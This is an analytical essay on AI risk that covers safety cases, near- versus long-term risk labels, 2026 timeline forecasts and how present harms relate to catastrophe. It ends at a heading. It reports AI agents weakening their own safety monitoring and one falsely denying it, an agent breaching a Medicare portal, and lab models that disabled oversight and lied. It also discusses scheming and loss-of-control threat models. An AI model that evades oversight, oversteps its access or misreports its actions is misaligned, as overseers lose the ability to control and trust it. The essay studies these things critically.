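The other difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept. British safety law requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so a firm may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems infinitely severe, and suggest that this rule eases the problem. The rule helps only if somebody gives extinction a finite value. Otherwise, no precaution can cost too much, and the firm could never justify releasing the model.

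Despite these difficulties, they are right that a record of the system's development, though it cannot replace tests, can reveal hazards that the testers did not think of, as the hospital's revised leaflets show. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) also support this view in *Alignment Plausibility*. They argue that evidence from a single point in time is insufficient for language models in health care, because the same question can get different answers and a model's behaviour can drift after release. They are particularly concerned about harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on a chatbot or the gradual reinforcement of a false belief.

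None of the hospital's 3,000 tests would detect a patient who asks the assistant about her heart tablets every night and has stopped talking to her doctor. Each answer could be correct even though the overall pattern is harmful. To notice it, someone would have to follow her conversations over time, as a supervisor follows a therapist's work with a patient.

Williams and colleagues propose that regulators ask for "alignment plausibility", a demonstration that a system's stated values, training and supervision are together consistent with good outcomes. They take the idea from biological plausibility in medicine, where the maker of a new device explains why it should work and also shows that it does. An explanation cannot replace test results, since many plausible treatments have failed in trials. Williams and colleagues accept this and ask for evidence from before and after release, so their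 proposal adds to the safety case but does not remove the problems of testing.

### Whether anyone can write a convincing case

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, has two doubts about safety cases. One, according to Feakins and colleagues, is that they have bad "epistemic effects", and he believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may look for reasons to believe it and overlook reasons for doubt.

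Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form to complete. The phrase appears in Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues regard Greenblatt's objection as close to their own, and think developers can avoid the problem by gathering evidence about hazards throughout development. That should help, although the Nimrod shows that a long tradition of safety cases does not by itself prevent paper safety.

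Greenblatt's other doubt would remain even if every author were scrupulously honest. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, considers AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work, and asks whether a company could show with high confidence that such a system posed very little risk to humanity. He thinks this is unlikely if the system arrives soon, for two main reasons:

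- **Security.** The company would have to protect the model from the world's most capable states, because thieves could run a stolen copy without the safeguards. Greenblatt thought that no company was likely to manage this within four years, particularly without "a crippling tax on productivity".
- **Scheming.** The company would need evidence that the model was not secretly working against it. He expects known methods to have difficulty providing enough, and thinks other strategies are unlikely to reduce the risk sufficiently in the time available.

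Nearly two of those four years have passed. Greenblatt's argument is a forecast, and better security or better ways of reading a model's internal workings could prove it wrong. But it does not depend on the format of the safety case. A company could follow Feakins and colleagues' method from the first day of design and still lack the evidence he considers necessary.

If he is right, a company that has promised a safety case must either delay the model or accept a weaker argument. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish reports on the risks they have found. A report on the hospital's assistant might state that the test results are consistent with up to ten dangerous answers a month, that nobody knows how many tests the assistant recognised as tests, and that nobody has looked for harm over longer periods. A safety case could contain the same facts, but its author would have to conclude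 that the assistant was acceptably safe. That requirement is useful if an independent reviewer can reject the case and keep the assistant out of use. If the author's own manager makes the decision, the risk report is probably more honest, because its author can admit what nobody knows without weakening a case for safety.

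## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean when applied to AI risk

The hospital's safety case deals with harm that could happen this month, whereas Greenblatt's doubts concern much more capable AI. Writers on AI often call dangerous answers from a chatbot a "near-term" risk and loss of control over superhuman AI a "long-term" one. People use these labels to describe not only when the harm might happen, but also how advanced the AI is, how sure anyone can be of the harm, and how bad it would be.

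Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, list five things that the labels run together:

- when an issue arises;
- what kind of AI capabilities it involves;
- how well people understand it, or how speculative it is;
- how much is at stake and how many people it affects;
- how long its consequences last.

They then reduce the list to four dimensions, each of which is a scale and not a choice between two options:

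- **Capabilities:** from today's AI systems to much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** from immediate effects on society to effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** from well-understood issues to speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** from impacts of any size to only those that may be especially large.

The "term" in "near-term" and "long-term" could refer to AI's capabilities or to its impacts. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing what to work on, since some researchers want to work on problems they know are real and others on problems that could do the most damage.

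The shorter list no longer separates when a harm begins from how long it lasts, because "impacts" covers both. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, take up the four dimensions and raise duration again. They suggest that some people may discount work on today's problems because they expect those problems to have no lasting effects.

### Definitions that change dimension halfway

Some authors define "near-term" on one dimension and "long-term" on another. Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), for example, defines short-term issues by date and long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI is. Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines both terms by the type of AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) uses certainty as well as time. Prunkl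 and Whittlestone quote Edward Parson and colleagues, who also consider severity.

| Source | "Near-term" or "short-term" | "Long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Issues that society faces today (time) | Issues that arise only or mostly with much more advanced AI (capabilities) |
| Baum | AI that exists or is close (capabilities) | AI that could radically transform the world (capabilities) |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Immediate or imminent challenges (time and certainty) | Later concerns that are "less certain" (time and certainty) |
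| Parson and colleagues | AI uses that exist or that people expect imminently (time) | "Existential risks of extreme AI advances" (extremity) |

By Brundage's definitions, an issue can be both short-term and long-term, or neither. If much more advanced AI arrived next year and caused an accident, the accident would be both, because society would already be dealing with a long-term issue. If today's software causes a new kind of harm in 2040, that harm is neither, because it is not an issue now and does not require more advanced AI. Brundage admitted that the distinction "is not very solid", since advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected.

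Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, counts six dimensions to the distinction between near-term and long-term AI, including feasibility and urgency. The paper defines near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to use, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum points out that "near-term AI" under this definition could stay in use for decades. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H, a bomber from the 1960s, through the 2050s, so if engineers gave it today's algorithms and never replaced them, it would run near-term AI for another three decades.

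### Four issues on five scales

The table places four issues on the dimensions and splits "impacts" into when harm begins and how long it lasts. Some entries are judgements that a reader could dispute.

| | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted cyberattack | Large-scale job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needed | Today's | Today's, though better AI makes attacks worse | Today's for some jobs, perhaps far more advanced AI for most | Probably more advanced than today's |
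| When harm begins | Already | Already | Gradually | In a few years, in decades or never, depending on the forecaster |
| How long it lasts | Years, if a rejection changes a career | Usually days to months | Years or decades | Possibly for ever |
| Certainty | High | High for small attacks, lower for disastrous ones | Disputed | Disputed |
| Severity | Serious for each applicant | From a stolen password to a region without working hospitals | Severe for very many people | Up to human extinction |

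Biased hiring software belongs in the near-term cluster on every row except duration. Lawmakers already treat it as a problem, and Stix and Maas mention an American law on the use of AI in job interviews. On duration, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make society irreversibly more unequal. Loss of control fits the long-term cluster on every row, except that some forecasters expect it in the near term.

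The other two issues fit neither cluster. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Cyberattacks are therefore a current issue with current AI, but the worst could do as much damage as many harms that people call long-term.

Some writers class job loss as near-term and others as long-term. Brundage lists "relatively small-scale worker displacement" as short-term, and Baum's 2018 paper includes disruption of labour markets among the concerns of people who focus on near-term AI. Baum noted in 2020 that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh count wide-scale loss of jobs as long-term. These writers may not disagree, since they have different amounts of job loss in mind. Replacing ten clerks at the hospital is near-term and replacing ten million workers across all employers is long-term, but none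 of the definitions gives a number at which the label changes.

### The neglected middle

Prunkl and Whittlestone complain that two clusters hide whatever lies between them. They want more research on what medicine or policing might look like in five to ten years, and on systems more capable than today's but well short of human level. They also want studies of the lasting effects of existing AI, such as changes in what people expect to keep private. They place most of their own work in this last area, partly because others had neglected it.

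Baum's 2020 paper supports them, as it found only two earlier studies explicitly about medium-term AI. It also suggests that the medium term might remain little studied because it could be a "dead zone", too unclear for people who want solid problems and too minor for people who want to prevent catastrophes.

This is weak evidence that researchers ignored medium-term topics. Baum accepts that a lot of work touches on them without using the name, and neither paper counts publications. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, concludes that dividing problems into near-term and long-term may oversimplify the field. If so, much of the seemingly missing medium-term research may already exist, and the labels make it hard to see.

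### A dispute about dates that was not about dates

Prunkl and Whittlestone's other complaint is that the labels lead researchers to misread one another. They give the example of a 2016 argument over *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that AI much smarter than people could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, replied with a survey of leading AI researchers. It had one question, which was when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives percentages for the 80 replies, which work out as follows:

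| Answer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 54 |
| Never | 20 |

Etzioni concluded from a survey that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey never asked about threats. Bostrom had written that his argument did not require AI to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Russell had taken part in the survey and answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, yet he was worried. Bostrom's survey did ask about harm, and more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

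Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time. That seems right. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which is a reason to doubt that early work would be useful but does not show that the danger is small.

People still use "long-term" to mean "extreme". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasts them with "immediate" risks. This usage makes it hard to describe an existential threat that is also immediate.

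### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also think companies are not on track to align the automated researcher, so they see a classic "long-term" risk as perhaps a year away. In Etzioni's survey, only six of the 80 researchers chose the period that includes 2027.

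Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates for the automated researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. Their dates had already moved a good deal during the year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

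The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a rough overall figure for 2039:

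0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The typical expert on the panel gives about a one-in-five chance by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a higher chance of a more demanding outcome before 2028. The superforecasters' median year, 2047, is close to the experts' median.

The panel answered about six months before METR published its estimate, and one of its shorter-term forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even if the panel's forecasts are too slow for programming, they could be right for the many occupations in which success is harder to check. The evidence favours earlier dates than the panel gave, but not strongly enough to settle on 2027.

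Developers can plan for very capable AI without settling when it will arrive. Shah and colleagues treat its arrival before 2030 as plausible and conclude that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place if it came soon.

### What still separates the clusters

Suppose the hospital signs a ten-year contract in January 2027 for software that ranks job applicants, and the software is biased. This "near-term" harm could continue until the end of 2036. The "long-term" risk of losing control of advanced AI could begin in the contract's first year if Lifland and colleagues are right, but probably begins after the contract ends if the panel is right. The two issues are therefore separated in time under some forecasts but not others. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on "near-term risk from loss of control", a phrase that would have sounded contradictory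 in 2017.

The time labels are still used. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sorts risks into current, short-term, mid-term and long-term.

Severity distinguishes AI safety research from AI ethics research better than timing does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers in the two fields. Only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk, while the ethics papers had much more about current and near-term effects on working conditions and the environment. Word counts measure what researchers write about rather than what they believe, but these counts suggest that the two fields still differ on how extreme a harm has to be before they write about it.

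The clusters also differ somewhat in how certain the risks are. Nobody doubts that criminals use AI, but experts' assessments of loss of control range from implausible to likely enough to matter, according to the security association ASIS International's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*. Clearer evidence either way could narrow this difference.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, classifies AI risks by severity and certainty, without dates. It finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems already cause considerable harm, while effects on employment and education are building up gradually. Catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but the conditions that would trigger them are poorly understood. The report's recommendations don't depend on when advanced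 AI arrives: quick containment for frequent harms, sustained monitoring for gradual ones, and tests before release where the damage might be irreversible.

Prunkl and Whittlestone advise writers to say which dimension they mean. Statements like "Today's software is already rejecting good applicants" and "More advanced AI might escape control, perhaps within two years" are longer than "near-term" and "long-term", but readers can check or dispute each part.

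### Long-term risk and longtermism

**Longtermism** is an ethical view that is easily confused with the belief that AI poses long-term risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it as the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority". Baum's 2018 paper traces it to a principle of equality: if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. Baum adds that this outlook is "not fundamentally about AI", and a longtermist could decide that nuclear war matters more. People can also worry about AI catastrophes without being longtermists. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Longtermism raises the stakes because many longtermists also count the loss of everything humanity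 might have become. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts a definition of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an existential risk is one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading existential risk, so strong doubts about that risk would weaken their case for putting it ahead of poverty or disease, even for someone who accepted their ethics.

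## How reports connect present harms with catastrophic risk

A report can connect today's harms with a future catastrophe without dating either of them. Bengio and colleagues do this in the *International AI Safety Report* by grouping risks according to their source. Each of their three categories contains harms that have already happened and harms that may never happen:

- **Malicious use** includes fake sexual images of real people, and also biological weapons.
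- **Malfunctions** include invented citations in legal briefs, and also a loss of control that some experts think could end in human extinction.
- **Systemic risks** include weaker demand for young workers in jobs such as writing, and also a future in which AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people.

This arrangement suggests that the mild and extreme harms in a category have something in common, but it doesn't show that they do. There are four arguments for a connection, and they need different evidence and have different weaknesses.

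### How four documents choose and arrange risks

Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including some that already cause documented harm. They dropped subjects such as bias and privacy to concentrate on what scientists understand least and to complement broader assessments by others, including a new United Nations panel.

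The international report applies its limit to frontier models loosely, since it includes fake sexual images, which can be made without one. The Singapore contributors blame much of the recent growth in such images on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Harms that the international report leaves out, such as biased hiring software, are therefore not necessarily less serious than those it includes.

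The Singapore document of July 2026 sorts research priorities into seven policy areas, which include child safety and users' mental health alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The contributors acknowledge that knowledge of these areas is uneven. They call the science of child safety "comparatively mature", with adoption as the main obstacle, while assessments of loss of control still rely largely on prediction.

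The contributors also made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, beside risk assessment, development and control. Resilience work prepares society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. The contributors added it because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. For example, they cite a finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had reported sexual deepfakes of themselves within a year. They also cite a rise of over 26,000% in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, which is harder to interpret because such a large percentage usually means that the starting number was small.

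The broadest of these documents is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in 2025, and according to the United Nations (2026), its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Its chapter on security names four prominent alignment risks: "bias, AI-initiated deception, sycophancy and loss of control". Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. The panel's co-chairs emphasise different dangers. In UN News (2026), the journalist Maria Ressa calls information integrity "the core of the battle", while Yoshua Bengio warns that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

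Qiao and colleagues, in their report for the World Internet Conference, keep catastrophic and existential risks apart, in one of five categories.

| Document | How it groups risks | Where catastrophe appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | By source | In the same categories as current harms | Bias, environment, privacy, copyright |
| Singapore contributors, July 2026 | By policy area | In several areas, one of them for loss of control | Policy research, narrow AI systems |
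| United Nations panel, July 2026 | By domain | Mainly under security, beside bias and sycophancy | Military uses |
| Qiao and colleagues, November 2026 | By type of impact | In a category of its own | Military uses |

The first three documents all connect present harms with catastrophe, but they are not independent. Bengio had a leading role in each, and the panel cites the international report for its account of alignment. Their agreement therefore adds little support beyond the arguments themselves.

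### The same defect in a more capable system

The panel's list of alignment risks suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Many present harms come from defects in the way developers train AI.
2. More capable systems will have the same defects.
3. A defect does more damage in a more capable system.

If all three are true, a small harm today and a catastrophe later could be the same problem at different scales.

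Sycophancy is a good example of the claim about training, because chatbots can learn it from users' approval. Approval can also teach a system to mislead the people who check its work. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The same flawed feedback could therefore produce both a chatbot that flatters its users and a system that deceives its overseers.

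Many other present harms do not come from a defect of this kind. A model that produces a fake sexual image has done what its user asked, so training it to follow users' wishes more closely would not help the victim.

Whether a defect persists depends on what training rewards. Bengio and colleagues report that models invent facts less often than they used to, but early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their feedback. A more capable model should be more accurate if its developer rewards accuracy, but it may just get better at appearing accurate if the developer accidentally rewards that.

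The claim about damage is the easiest to defend, because a more capable system is usually given more work and less supervision. Suppose the hospital assistant, which gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, causes one injury a month. The hospital then replaces it with an agent that orders medicines itself. The agent makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 orders, but it places 50,000 orders a month. If nobody checks the orders, the agent causes five injuries a month, even though its error rate is a tenth of the assistant's.

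However, a catastrophe may require abilities that today's systems lack. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system would need three things to escape control: the capability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They distinguish such an escape from the unwanted behaviour of today's systems. For example, an early chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you", which nobody had intended, but they consider it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow worse ones.

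This objection matters for remedies as well as forecasts. Developers can correct a weak model's faults by looking for bad behaviour and training against it, because the model cannot hide that behaviour. A model that recognises tests might respond to the same training by hiding the behaviour better. As an early sign of this, Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for trying to evade oversight can lead them to produce outputs that evade monitoring. Sycophancy and some kinds of deception may well have a common cause, but a method that stops current chatbots from flattering users may not work on later models.

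### Measures that serve both purposes

The same measures might reduce both present and catastrophic harms, even if those harms have different causes. The Singapore contributors list several that apply to all seven of their policy areas, including agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators and shared incident reports. Monitoring users can help a company find people who want to build weapons and people whose conversations with a chatbot are making them ill. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats, and other research in which it kept them from being able to produce child sexual abuse material.

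This argument works only if the same measure reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk. It isn't enough for two different measures to both be called audits. An audit for flattery needs psychologists and long conversations, while an audit for weapons knowledge needs biologists and secure rooms. The two may have little in common beyond the auditors' right to examine the model.

Measures that rely on learning from mistakes are the least likely to carry over from present harms to catastrophic risks. Suppose a fault in the hospital's agent would injure one patient a month for two years. Staff report the first injury and engineers correct the fault just after the second, so the report prevents 22 of the 24 injuries. If the fault instead let somebody start a pandemic the first time it occurred, the same reporting system would not prevent it. Reports of near misses could help, but only if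 the fault produced near misses first.

The Singapore contributors recognise this difficulty and recommend practising on present threats. Their example is cybersecurity after the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. According to the United Nations panel, advanced models helped raise the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Defenders who learn to repair software this quickly will be better prepared for the next generation of attackers. This reasoning is convincing for cyberattacks, because trivial and disastrous ones call for similar repairs, but less so for loss of control, where a small incident might not resemble a large one.

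Measures against one harm can also worsen another. User monitoring requires companies to read or analyse private conversations, and the UN panel calls mass data collection "a formidable challenge to the right to privacy". Restricting open-weight models would make some misuse harder, but the panel points out that these models let countries adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data within their borders. A government that considered only catastrophic risk could therefore worsen present inequalities. Incident reporting and outside evaluation have fewer such drawbacks, so they are the best examples of measures that address both present harms and catastrophic risk.

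### Harms that add up

Present harms might also be part of a catastrophe rather than small versions of it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A **decisive** risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control from humanity. An **accumulative** risk, which would not require superintelligent AI, builds up through smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

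The argument has these steps:

1. Present harms damage the things that help a society recover, such as reliable news, trusted courts and human expertise.
2. The damage builds up faster than people repair it.
3. Beyond some point, an otherwise manageable shock causes permanent collapse.

Some evidence supports the first step. The United Nations panel describes a "liar's dividend", in which somebody caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. In one laboratory experiment, a model built to persuade shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Evidence outside the laboratory is more modest. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, about two per country. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that people use AI for manipulation, but not yet widely.

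A simple model shows what the second step requires. Let D be the total damage to society, h the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that people repair each year. Next year's damage is then

(1 − r) × D + h

If h and r stay the same, the total settles at

h ÷ r

If a society suffers 5 units of new damage a year and repairs 25% of existing damage each year, damage levels off at 20 units. If it repairs only 5%, damage levels off at 100. A society that collapses at 50 units would survive in the first case but not in the second. Steady harm therefore doesn't have to end in catastrophe. The danger comes from harms that keep growing or that reduce people's ability to repair damage.

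Some AI harms could weaken people's ability to catch later errors. The UN panel notes that AI-mediated news may threaten the finances of journalism, which helps a society find and correct falsehoods. Similarly, if a hospital's pharmacists rely on an AI assistant for five years, they may lose the habit of checking for dangerous combinations of medicines. A faulty update that they would have caught in the first year could then injure many patients.

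Nobody has measured h or r for a real society. The UN panel acknowledges that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood", and that the evidence consists of snapshots. The third step is therefore the weakest. Societies have recovered from world wars and pandemics, so a critic can reasonably ask why damage from AI would be permanent. Without an answer, almost any harm could count as a step towards extinction, and the theory would not help a government decide which harms to tackle first.

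**Gradual disempowerment**, an idea from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is one possible explanation of how harm from AI could become permanent. The Singapore contributors treat it as a route to loss of control. In this scenario, AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence as people hand over more work and decisions. This could be hard to reverse, because governments and companies that no longer depend on people's work or cooperation have less reason to listen to them. This explanation of permanence is more specific than a general collapse, but it is still a forecast.

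Qiao and colleagues recognise that AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another", yet their scheme puts catastrophe in a separate category. A government that divided its work the same way might have one office for false information and another for catastrophic risk, with nobody watching how false information could lead to catastrophe.

### Early incidents as evidence

An incident can be informative even if it does little damage. The Singapore contributors describe research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussions of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered the subject, so tracking the forum would have given useful warning. But in that case the early signs and the later problem were of the same kind. Learning about a catastrophe from a minor incident requires assuming that the incident reflects a lasting tendency, that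 later systems will share its cause, and that it happened in conditions resembling those of a catastrophe.

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much an incident should change somebody's mind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the incident would be if the worrying explanation were true, divided by how probable it would be otherwise. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that her company's agents have a lasting tendency to evade oversight. An incident that is ten times as likely if the agents have this tendency raises her estimate to about 53%, and one that is only twice as likely raises it to about 18%. However alarming the incident looks, if a harmless bug would explain it equally well, her estimate should stay at 10%.

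Laboratory results are often weak evidence because of how researchers obtained them. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", then disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it. That instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, and so less informative about ordinary use. The Singapore contributors regard experiments on abilities such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown as "early evidence about specific component capabilities", not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

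Dangers that appear only in more capable systems also limit this argument, because they produce no early incidents. If today's systems were unable to escape, several years without an escape would provide almost no evidence about more capable systems that could.

### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's disclosures allow a test of these arguments on real cases. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Three of the incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged bear most directly on larger risks:

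- **The Medicare portal.** In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".
- **The weakened monitoring.** On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

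The monitoring cases are stronger evidence than the laboratory results because the agents weakened a real safeguard under routine instructions. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems did not consistently show the abilities needed for loss of control outside the laboratory. Two cases do not show that the behaviour is consistent, but they make it harder to dismiss as a product of artificial experiments.

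These cases do not show what the agents were trying to achieve. If an agent weakened the monitoring because it was too persistent in finishing a task, the case is weak evidence about whether it would seek power or resist shutdown. The false denial may not have been deception either. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", and a single false statement could be an error. Weakening the monitoring also does not show that an agent could keep running if its operators tried to stop it.

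The argument from shared defects holds even if OpenAI's innocent explanation is right. An agent that removes safeguards to finish its work is dangerous whatever its motive, and more so if it controls something important. At the hospital, an overly persistent agent might switch off the filter that holds back dose changes because the filter was slowing it down. People could correct that without first settling whether the agent had a hidden goal.

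The total of 19 cases is little guide to how common such behaviour is. The rate would be one in 1,000 if OpenAI's agents had carried out 19,000 comparable tasks, but one in a million if they had carried out 19 million. Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. The cluster in May and June does not establish a trend, because it could reflect a particular model, closer checking in those months or a delay in publishing later cases.

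The Medicare breach is most useful as evidence about safety measures, particularly prompt notification. It shows that an agent can harm an organisation that never chose to use it, but its minor effects on one portal do not show that agents could bring down a health system. The delay in notification from June to September is the bigger concern, because for about three months the Australian government could not use what had happened to check its other systems. Being able to make those checks quickly would have been useful here, and it would be essential after a serious breach.

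Few countries are ready to receive such reports. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The United Nations panel notes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. A duty limited to serious incidents could still miss breaches that have minor effects but might give a warning.

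### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how much to do about catastrophic risk while the evidence is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues call this the **evidence dilemma**. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that do not work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

Rapid AI progress makes waiting riskier. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continues and a law takes two years to pass, systems will be able to complete such tasks about 11 to 64 times as long by the time it takes effect. Lawmakers who relied on tests from the start of those two years would be regulating systems that companies had already replaced.

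The dilemma is mildest where present harms resemble later ones. A government can require secure monitoring of agents because of what has already happened at OpenAI, and the rule is worthwhile even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The dilemma is most severe for dangers that appear suddenly in more capable systems, because there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

The evidence dilemma hardly applies to some present harms. Nobody needs more research to know that AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful, and the Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. There was not enough incentive to use those methods. A company or government that cited the evidence dilemma as a reason to delay in such cases would be misusing it.

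Governments can require companies to produce evidence about uncertain risks. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to adopt such measures, including safety evaluations, disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers. The Singapore contributors also recommend the structured methods that engineers use to analyse possible nuclear accidents. These measures are easier to reverse than a ban, and they can show that a risk is smaller than feared.

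Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would trigger stronger action. For example, a rule might require a company to suspend an agent that disables its monitoring, and to notify the authorities within three days. Setting the rule in advance avoids a long argument after the incident, but somebody still has to choose the trigger, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet know which combinations of abilities would make loss of control likely. The Singapore contributors say that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, so a rule that applied only after public release could come too late.

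## Whether attention to long-term risk distracts from present harms

Lawmakers who spend an afternoon on AI systems that might one day escape control cannot spend it on software that already rejects good job applicants. Some critics therefore call warnings of catastrophe a distraction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name this objection the **distraction argument**. It has three premises:

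1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Warnings of catastrophe draw a large share of them.
3. Without the warnings, that share would go to problems AI causes now.

If all three are true, people whom AI harms today lose out.

### The argument in its proponents' words

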